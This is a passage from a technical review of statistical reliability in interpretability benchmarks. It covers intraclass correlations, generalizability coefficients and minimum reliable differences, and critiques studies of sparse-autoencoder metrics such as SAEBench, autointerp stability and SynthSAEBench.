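Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the main alternative. After removing the overall mean from the data, it finds the variance components that would make the observed scores most probable. REML can use incomplete tables, whereas Smith and colleagues' software accepts only balanced data without gaps. On a complete table the two approaches agree unless a mean-square estimate is negative, when REML normally returns zero for that component.

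### Three intraclass correlations from one table

The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between the objects of measurement, has several versions, which differ in what they count as error. The table above gives these values:

- ICC(3,1), or consistency, counts only the residual: 0.038/(0.038 + 0.0067) = 0.85.
- ICC(2,1), or absolute agreement, also counts differences between inputs: 0.038/(0.038 + 0.011 + 0.0067) = 0.68.
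- ICC(1,1), the one-way version, ignores which score belongs to which input and treats all variation within a method as noise. It gives 0.67.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three. If they nearly agree, no condition shifts the scores systematically. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, some conditions do, and the one-way version is then "invalid and misleading". Its formula, with *k* scores per object, shows why:

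$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_{between} - MS_{within}}{MS_{between} + (k-1)\,MS_{within}}$$

A shift that raises every object's score under one condition doesn't change the ranking but increases the mean square within objects. A large enough shift makes the ICC negative even if the ranking is fairly consistent.

### Which facet to sample more

The ICC describes a single score. For an average over $n_i$ inputs and $n_p$ perturbations, the relative generalizability coefficient is

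$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_i n_p}}$$

The generalizability coefficient leaves out the input and perturbation terms because they shift all methods' scores by the same amount. With only one facet, it reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula. With two, it can show that a benchmark is adding more inputs when more perturbations would improve reliability further, or the reverse.

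Take invented components of 0.010 for method, 0.060 for method-by-input, 0.005 for method-by-perturbation and 0.030 for the residual. With 100 inputs and one perturbation, the error is 0.0006 + 0.005 + 0.0003 = 0.0059, so the coefficient is 0.010/0.0159 = 0.63. Other designs give:

| Inputs | Perturbations | Scores per method | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.63 |
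| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.84 |

With only one perturbation, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.010/0.015 = 0.67, however many inputs are used. Dividing the same 100 scores among four perturbations gives a higher coefficient than 10,000 scores with one. The method-by-perturbation component limits the coefficient, even though it is the smallest and the method-by-input component is the largest, because the benchmark averages over many inputs but uses only one perturbation. Researchers should therefore compare the components after dividing each by the number of conditions sampled.

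Gui's essay-scoring data have the same pattern. Twenty-four automated scoring systems, built from six text encoders and four types of scoring model, graded two essays from each of 300 candidates. The residual was the largest component, with 34 per cent of the variance, while the candidate-by-task component had under 10 per cent. But the residual is averaged over 48 scores per candidate and the candidate-by-task component over only two tasks, so the candidate-by-task component causes more than half of the error in a candidate's average. The coefficient was 0.773, and by the formula it would rise to 0.79 with twice as many encoders or to 0.84 with twice as many tasks.

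Some uses of a score, such as comparing numbers from different papers, depend on its level as well as the ranking, and they call for the absolute coefficient, also called dependability. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains that absolute error adds the main effects of the facets to the relative error, so the absolute coefficient can never exceed the relative one. In the invented example, suppose the input component is 0.040, the perturbation component 0.020 and their interaction 0.010. With 100 inputs and one perturbation, the absolute coefficient is 0.27 and the relative coefficient is 0.63. Methods scored in the same benchmark are then moderately comparable, but scores from two papers that chose different perturbations are hardly comparable. In Gui's data the main effects were tiny, and the absolute coefficient was 0.763.

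### Choosing the object of measurement

The same component can be signal for one question and error for another. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested language models on four safety benchmarks and asked whether one overall score could describe each model. If a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another, its overall score depends on which benchmarks the evaluator chose, so the model-by-benchmark component counts as error. Hung asked language models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, to learn how each model ranks them. The model-by-outcome component is the signal in that study, and the error is the change in a model's ranking from one prompt format to another. This error was large enough that five formats gave a coefficient of 0.348, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

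Autointerpretability scores can be used to find the most interpretable features in an SAE or to find the best SAE architecture. The first use requires scores that distinguish individual features. The second requires scores that distinguish architectures, and each architecture's score is an average over many features. A metric can be unreliable for comparing features but reliable for comparing architectures.

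### How stable a feature's score is

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is the most detailed study of this variation in autointerpretability. The researchers used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its description.

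Each experiment changed one part of the pipeline:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), the web text of C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- **Explainer:** descriptions by Gemini Flash or by GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description and three rewordings.

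Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The ICCs, with features as the object of measurement, were as follows (Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B):

| Varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
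| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The researchers call values below 0.50 poor, and every metric falls below 0.50 when the corpus or the draw changes. When the description is reworded, most metrics do not fall that low, but fuzzing does, and the researchers advise against relying on it alone. None of the experiments scored the same description twice on the same passages, so the low values for fuzzing could come from the wording or from randomness in the scorer.

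The negative values for simulation arise because the scores of all features shifted together between draws, and the one-way ICC used in the paper counts such shifts as disagreement. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. The paper's interpretation, that repeated draws rank the features less consistently than chance, is therefore wrong. A consistency ICC ignores these shifts, and it can be estimated from the published means, standard deviations and ICCs. It is about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia-160M and between about 0.01 and 0.12 for all four negative entries, which means the rankings are close to random but no worse.

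The five draws' averages differ by more than 0.6, and the draws come in the same order on both language models. If each feature had its own independent random selection, averaging over some 240 features would leave differences of only a few hundredths. Something common to all features must therefore distinguish the draws. One possibility is that a random seed picks the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages, some high on the list and others low. In that case, much of the draw effect would come from how strongly the chosen passages activate the feature, which a researcher could hold constant.

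The researchers also compared the ten highest-scoring features under each pair of conditions. The Jaccard index divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear on either list, so two top tens with five features in common score 5/15 = 0.33. Dividing by the value expected from random lists gives the lift, where 1 is chance:

| Varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
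|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.68 / 0.97 | 4.34 / 9.22 | 2.81 / 1.65 | 3.85 / 4.57 |
| Draw | 0.82 / 0.97 | 2.09 / 0.99 | 6.19 / 4.52 | 1.68 / 2.22 |
| Explainer | 12.15 / 6.07 | 2.56 / 6.07 | 8.58 / 8.60 | 20.83 / 3.82 |
| Paraphrase | 28.22 / 43.76 | 42.87 / 43.76 | 9.25 / 12.07 | 42.87 / 30.20 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 42.87 for detection under paraphrase in one place and 43.87 in another. The first is the Pythia-160M value, and the second appears to be an error for 43.76, the Apertus-8B value. A lift of 42.87 means that the two top-ten lists share nine features. Under a new draw, the top-ten lists by simulation score usually share no features, so picking the ten best features from a single run is almost the same as picking at random.

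Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because some reflect real differences in what a feature responds to. One feature of Pythia-160M was active on passages about bacteria in the Pile and on passages about computer viruses in the code corpus. Such a feature may deserve a different description and score in each corpus. The researchers reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and cite a lift of 0.68 on both models. In the appendix, however, 0.68 is the value for all four corpora together, and only for Pythia-160M. Comparing two separate samples from the Pile would have been a better test, because any difference between them could not come from the subject matter.

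### Whether this makes architecture comparisons unsafe

The headline finding of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is that pipeline choices account for more variance than the architecture of the SAE. The researchers compared three architectures: a standard SAE, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active per token, and Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of features. They estimated the components with REML. The appendix gives these percentages (again Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B), some of which differ from those in the main text:

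| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The percentages do not support the researchers' broad conclusion that someone who compares two architectures on one corpus with one draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to the architectures. The test compares architecture's share with the sum of the other four components. For detection on Apertus-8B, architecture has a larger share than either the explainer or the wording alone. The five percentages also add up to about 100, so they are not shares of the total variance, which would also include differences between features and a residual.

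A bigger problem is that the rows seem to measure different things. The published averages for simulation on Pythia-160M allow a direct comparison:

| Varied | Lowest average | Highest average | Variance of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.124 | 0.522 | 0.0570 |
| Architecture | 0.602 | 0.756 | 0.0059 |
| Corpus | 0.567 | 0.705 | 0.0035 |
| Paraphrase | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.0003 |
| Explainer | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.0001 |

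Here the architectures differ more than the corpora do, yet the REML analysis attributes 38 per cent of the variation to corpus and 2 per cent to architecture. This is probably because the corpus share includes changes in individual features' scores from one corpus to the next. The architecture share includes only differences between the architectures' averages, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another.

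Variation between individual features matters a great deal when choosing features, but it mostly averages out over 250 of them. On simulation, sampling 250 features per architecture would add a variance of only about 0.0004 to each average, compared with a variance of 0.0059 between architectures. If that were the only error, the generalizability coefficient for architectures would be about 0.93, even though the consistency ICC for single features is 0.12.

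Another source of error is that the ranking of architectures could change with the draw or the corpus. A comparison on one draw is safe only if this interaction is small. The study cannot estimate the interaction because its design is only partly crossed. The researchers varied the draw for one architecture and varied the architecture under one set of conditions. If the architecture-by-draw component were 0.005, the coefficient with one draw would fall to about 0.5, and using five draws would bring it back to about 0.8. Researchers could estimate the component by scoring every architecture on the same several draws.

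The evidence against comparing scores from different papers is much stronger. Absolute error applies to these comparisons, and a new draw moved the average simulation score by up to 0.65, four times the largest gap between architectures. Even within the study, the BatchTopK SAE for Apertus-8B has an average detection score of 0.700 in the architecture experiment and 0.617 in the explainer experiment, although the corpus, explainer and scorer were apparently the same. The other two architectures scored 0.619 and 0.618, so BatchTopK is either clearly ahead or level with them, depending on which experiment its score comes from.

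### A stability check and a reporting checklist

The researchers propose repeating the evaluation several times, varying one factor, before interpreting differences in autointerpretability scores. They prefer to vary the draw, because this takes the fewest resources and the draw often causes the most instability. A metric passes the check if its ICC across runs is at least 0.5 and its top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

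The overlap threshold is lenient, because with 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature already have a lift of 2.6. The ICC threshold is a sensible warning for anyone selecting individual features, but it is the wrong test for comparing architectures, because a metric could fail it and still rank architectures the same way on every draw. The one-way ICC used for draws also penalises shifts common to all features, so the consistency version is worth reporting too.

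Their reporting checklist has five entries:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The breakdown omits the scorer, which the researchers did not vary, although they acknowledge that it can influence the scores. A reader comparing two papers would also need information about the scorer. Similarity between descriptions cannot replace the stability measure, since the descriptions' average cosine similarity across draws was about 0.9.

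### How little a small panel determines

Three architectures are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If scores are normally distributed across architectures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Measuring more features makes each architecture's average more precise but does not reduce this uncertainty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* splits variance between SAE variants, training seeds and training snapshots, but has a similar limit because it includes only four variants.

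Gringras's study of safety scores shows how large the uncertainty can be. It has 60,112 scored responses from six language models. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps such as splitting a task among several copies. One model had no usable scores on one benchmark, so Gringras dropped that model and estimated the variance components from mean squares for the other five. The generalizability coefficient of the overall safety score was 0.251. Resampling the five models 10,000 times gave a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a useless overall score to a very reliable one.

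Small changes in the analysis moved the estimate almost as far. REML, which could keep the sixth model, gave 0.37. Leaving out one of the four benchmarks gave 0.58, and using the data before exclusions gave 0. Gringras also projected that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51, but the projection uses the same estimated components and is no more certain than they are. Gringras's conclusion is modest and seems right. Results from five models cannot justify relying on an overall safety score, but they do not show that such scores are unreliable.

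Comparisons of explanation methods often include only a few methods. Tomsett and colleagues, for instance, compared four saliency methods. Suppose the true coefficient for a benchmark is 0.80 and the residual is known almost exactly because there are thousands of inputs. With four methods, 95 per cent of estimates would still fall between 0 and 0.94, compared with 0.64 to 0.87 for 30 methods.

This uncertainty concerns methods in general, of which the panel is a sample. A researcher who only wants to know which of two particular methods scores higher does not need the variance among all possible methods, just the difference between the two averages and the error in that difference. The error still includes the method-by-input and method-by-perturbation components.

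## Whether a metric can separate two similar methods

Most proposed improvements to explanation methods are small. For example, changing how an SAE enforces sparsity might raise its benchmark score from 0.72 to 0.74. Whether that rise reflects a real improvement depends on the metric's discriminating power.

### Signal and noise

A method's true score on a metric is the average score it would get over infinitely many repeated scorings, though the metric may still measure the wrong thing. If τ is the standard deviation of true scores across methods, and σ is the standard deviation of a single score around the method's true score, then the signal-to-noise ratio τ/σ measures the metric's discriminating power for those methods.

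Now take two methods at random. If the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, the method with the higher true score also gets the higher observed score with probability 1/2 + arctan(τ/σ)/π:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Reliability | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

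The reliability column is the intraclass correlation, which equals (τ/σ)²/(1 + (τ/σ)²), so for one set of methods, reliability and τ/σ can each be calculated from the other. But high reliability across a varied set is weak evidence that the metric can separate two similar methods in it. If τ is 0.10 and σ is 0.01, reliability is 0.99, yet when two methods' true scores differ by 0.01, running each once ranks them correctly only 76 per cent of the time.

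A gap between two methods is statistically significant if equally good methods would rarely produce one as large. With enough repetitions, almost any gap becomes significant. If σ is 0.01, for example, 400 runs of each method are enough to make a gap of 0.002 significant. The effect size is the gap itself, and 0.002 may be too small to justify switching methods.

Some published signal-to-noise ratios don't measure discriminating power. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which introduces a Hindi language model, computes one by dividing a benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation. Adding 0.5 to every score would raise that ratio without making any two models easier to tell apart.

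### The minimum reliable difference

A researcher with one score for each of two methods needs to know how large a difference noise alone could produce. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. Noise would produce a difference larger than 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time.

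Usually nobody knows σ, only an estimate *s* from a few repeated runs. Student's *t* distribution allows for the error in that estimate by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, which is 2.776 for five runs (four degrees of freedom). The minimum reliable difference is then

$$|\Delta|^* = t \cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s = 3.93\,s$$

With *s* = 0.009 from five runs, the formula gives 0.035, so a rise from 0.72 to 0.74 is within the noise. The formula and the value of *s* come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's May 2026 audit.

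Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for σ is 0.6 to 2.9 times *s*, or 0.005 to 0.026 in this example. The threshold based on the true σ could therefore be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.072.

A real gap must also be larger than the threshold before a researcher can expect to detect it. If σ is exactly 0.009, the threshold is 0.025. When the real gap is 0.025, the measured gap will exceed the threshold only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. The real gap must be about 0.036 to be detected four times out of five.

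Averaging *S* runs of each method lowers the threshold to *t* · *s*√(2/*S*), where *t* has 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is then 2.27*s* for three runs and 1.46*s* for five, or 0.020 and 0.013 in the example. Chanin gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which are too low because they leave out the √2.

Repeating the evaluation captures only the variation that comes from measurement. Training either SAE again could also change its score, so a difference above the threshold shows that these two trained SAEs score differently but doesn't establish a difference between their architectures.

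### Paired comparisons and critical-difference diagrams

The formula treats the errors in the two scores as independent. If both methods are tested on the same datasets, a researcher can do better by subtracting the scores dataset by dataset. Here are invented accuracies for two SAEs:

| SAE | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
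| B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each SAE's accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.12, because some datasets are much harder than others. Treating the rows as unrelated samples gives the difference in means a standard error of 0.078, nearly four times the difference of 0.02. But the differences between the two SAEs on each of the five datasets hardly vary, and their mean has a standard error of only 0.003. The difference is therefore more than six standard errors, above the 2.776 needed. In general, pairing changes the variance of the difference from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Using the same random seed for both methods can help in the same way.

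For more than two methods, researchers often rank them on every dataset and draw a critical-difference diagram. This places the methods along a line by average rank, and a bar joins methods whose average ranks are too close to separate. In the common Nemenyi test, the critical difference for *k* methods on *N* datasets is

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where *q* allows for the number of pairs and is 2.57 for four methods at the 5 per cent level. Suppose SAEs A, B, C and D have average ranks of 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.1. On 113 datasets the critical difference is 0.44, so one bar joins A to B and another joins B to C, while D stands alone. A and C differ significantly although neither differs significantly from B, so a bar cannot mean that two methods are equal. On five datasets the critical difference is 2.1, and a single bar joins all four.

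Both techniques need datasets that provide independent evidence, so ten tasks taken from one dataset provide less evidence than ten separate datasets. Ranking also discards the size of each difference.

### The SAEBench metrics

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. Chanin, one of the co-authors, later audited the metrics that are meant to measure general quality:

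- Sparse probing selects the *k* features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as being in French. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only those features.
- The sae-probes metric is a later version of sparse probing with many more datasets.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that learned to recognise professions from biased data, in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that returns after setting to zero the *N* features most associated with gender.
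- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets to zero the *N* features that matter most for recognising one class, such as dentists. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the other classes.
- Autointerp is the detection score for descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen features.
- RAVEL tests whether changing feature values can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language. Its "cause" score measures the intended change, its "isolation" score the lack of other changes, and its "disentangle" score is the average of the two.

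As a formula, SCR is

$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

Suppose the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.60, removing the features raises it to 0.75, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 0.95. SCR is then (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.43. If accuracy drops by 0.20 for dentists and 0.03 for other professions, TPP is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. Chanin used reconstruction metrics as a reference, mainly the mean squared error between the original activations and the SAE's reconstructions.

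### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin scored one SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b, five times with different random seeds. In this table the number after a metric's name is *k* or *N*:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
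| Sparse probing, 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with ten features, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Chanin mostly describes the noise by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This is 1.2 per cent for sparse probing with one feature and 4.4 per cent for SCR with ten, although their standard deviations are almost the same. The percentages differ because accuracies are much larger than SCR scores, and that difference in size doesn't affect whether either metric can separate two SAEs.

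RAVEL's disentangle score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varies far less than either of them. Their standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018, so their errors must nearly cancel in the average. Apparently, runs that change the intended fact more often also disturb other facts more often.

Chanin repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, two of them for other language models, and writes that the standard deviations vary up to about twofold, but some vary much more. For SCR with 500 features, they range from 0.007 to 0.060. That is a more than eightfold difference, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference above 4.5-fold among four such estimates. Researchers should therefore measure the noise on the SAEs they are comparing instead of taking a threshold from the table.

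### Scores that fall during training

Chanin's next test assumes that an SAE gets better as it trains, so a good metric should rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, with 50 or 100 features active per token, and took 28 checkpoints of each. Scores for reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentangle all improved. TPP changed as follows per billion tokens, after the first 100 million:

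| SAE | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 | *N* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

Contrary to the audit's introduction, TPP does not get worse with training at *N* = 10, the setting the audit treats as standard. The introduction's claim is only partly true for *N* = 20, which Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results. SCR does worse than TPP. At *N* = 10 it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by about 0.09 over the run, three times the minimum reliable difference. At *N* = 50 and above it fell for all four SAEs.

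A good metric may not have to rise during training, because training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and this can favour worse features. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE can activate one feature for a pig instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammals except pigs" rather than "pig" and "mammal". They also found that SCR gets worse in larger SAEs of most architectures, and they suspect this is because broad features split into narrower ones. If features also split during training, removing a fixed number of them would remove less of each concept, and a fall in SCR would correctly reflect this. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that newer architectures reconstruct better but don't seem to give better probes in difficult conditions.

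A falling score therefore suggests that a metric is bad but does not prove it. The stronger evidence against TPP is that the same SAE's score rises at *N* = 10 and falls at *N* = 50, so the two versions cannot both track the SAE's overall quality.

Chanin computes signal-to-noise ratios from the same runs, dividing the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation between checkpoints after removing the trend. The ratio is 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 features, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL disentangle, 1.8 for autointerp and 0.7 for RAVEL isolation. Chanin calls picking a winner from one checkpoint roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less. That is too harsh, because by the formula above the pick would be right 84 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.8 and 69 per cent at 0.7.

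Measuring noise between checkpoints is common for language-model benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) discussed retraining models from new random starting points, but used the last few checkpoints of one run because they require no extra training. *Olmo 3* (2025) used this approach to drop noisy benchmarks. It works only if scores would not vary much more between retrained models than they do between checkpoints. Chanin trained each of these four SAEs once, so any random variation from training is counted as signal.

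### Four nearly identical SAEs

To measure that luck, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. They differ only in how many nested sizes each training step samples, from one to four. This is closer to the choices that researchers usually face. With nine checkpoints per run, each metric has 108 scores, and Chanin divides their variance between variants, training seeds and checkpoints. (Unlike the random-effects model, this calculation does not subtract the spread between variants that noise alone would produce.)

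| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint | Rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SCR, 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | −0.20 |
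| SCR, 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

Only seven of 34 metrics have a variant share above 0.20, which Chanin treats as reliable evidence of a difference between variants. These are four reconstruction metrics, sae-probes with one and five features, and RAVEL disentangle. In Chanin's simulation, pure noise produced a share that high in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

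That simulation treats all 27 scores of a variant as independent, although the same seed affects all nine checkpoints from a training run. If all the noise came from training seeds, the variant share would average about 0.25 even for identical variants. A fairer test is whether three times the ratio of the variant share to the seed share exceeds 4.07, the 5 per cent cut-off for this design. This value is about 10 for sae-probes with one feature and 8 with five, but only 2.9 for RAVEL disentangle, so the evidence that it separates the variants is weak. TPP with 500 features reaches about 15 despite its tiny variant share. Its scores fall so much during training that checkpoints account for nearly all the variance, but the variants keep almost the same order from seed to seed.

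For SCR with 20 features, the seed share is four times the checkpoint share. Checkpoint noise is therefore a poor substitute for retraining noise here, and SCR's signal-to-noise ratio of 3.5 to 3.9 is probably too high.

On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. If the best of the four variants were chosen at random for each seed, this would happen three times in eight, or on about 13 metrics. On another nine metrics, the same variant was best for all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance. Many of the metrics overlap, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the suite as a whole is not pure noise.

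Chanin also checked whether different metrics rank the SAEs similarly. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Among the variants, the correlation between sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten was −0.4. That figure is weak evidence of disagreement, because unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5 per cent of the time. The averages are more informative, though the one for the variants uses only one of the three training seeds.

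The largest problem with this panel is that the four variants may be equally good, in which case even a perfect metric would show no difference. Their consistent order on reconstruction metrics shows that they differ in reconstruction, but not whether their features differ in interpretability. The panel therefore cannot show that SCR or autointerp misses real differences in quality. It does show that if a researcher trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest SCR score, the choice will depend mostly on the random seed.

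Larger differences are easier to detect. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs beat other architectures by 30 to 40 per cent on some metrics, particularly SCR and absorption (a measure of how often a general feature such as "mammal" fails to fire on a specific case such as "pig"). At typical SCR scores of 0.2 to 0.3, a margin of that size is well above the noise from repeated evaluation.

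### A test with known features

To check whether a metric ranks SAEs by the right property, researchers need SAEs of known quality. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of about 34 features at varying strengths, plus a constant. Many features form trees, in which a specific feature (such as "dog") can be active only when a more general one ("animal") is.

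Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned feature with its own true feature and averages how closely their directions match. F1 measures whether learned features are active at the right times. Chanin then rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR with true features in place of professions and genders, but left out autointerp and RAVEL because they require real language.

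The SAEs have 4,096 features, enough for a quarter of the true ones. Chanin assumes that they learn the most frequent quarter and uses the rest as a control, on which scores should not depend on quality. These are the rank correlations with MCC, where few, medium and many mean 1, 4 and 16 features for probing and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR:

| Metric | Few | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
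| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, control (single features) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well here, although with 16 features nearly every SAE scores above 0.99 on single features while MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR gets worse as more features are removed. Even with ten removed, where it looks reasonable, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is strong evidence against SCR because it doesn't rely on a correlation or an assumption about training. The perfect SAE probably scores lower because it represents the unwanted concept with one or two features, so removing ten also deletes features that the classifier needs.

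This test and the training test give opposite results for TPP. With ten features, TPP rises during training but is unrelated to MCC, and with 500 it falls during training but has a correlation of 0.60 with MCC. At least one of the tests must be misleading about TPP. The correlations are even higher in the control, which suggests that TPP tracks something other than how well the features it tests are recovered.

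The choice of ground truth also matters. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, but the two often conflict, because allowing more active features tends to lower F1 while MCC holds steady or rises. Sparse probing of single features with *k* = 16 has a correlation of 0.49 with MCC but −0.22 with F1. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranges from −0.10 to 0.90 across altered versions of the synthetic data, but each of those extremes comes from five SAEs, which is too few to tell us much about how fragile SCR is.

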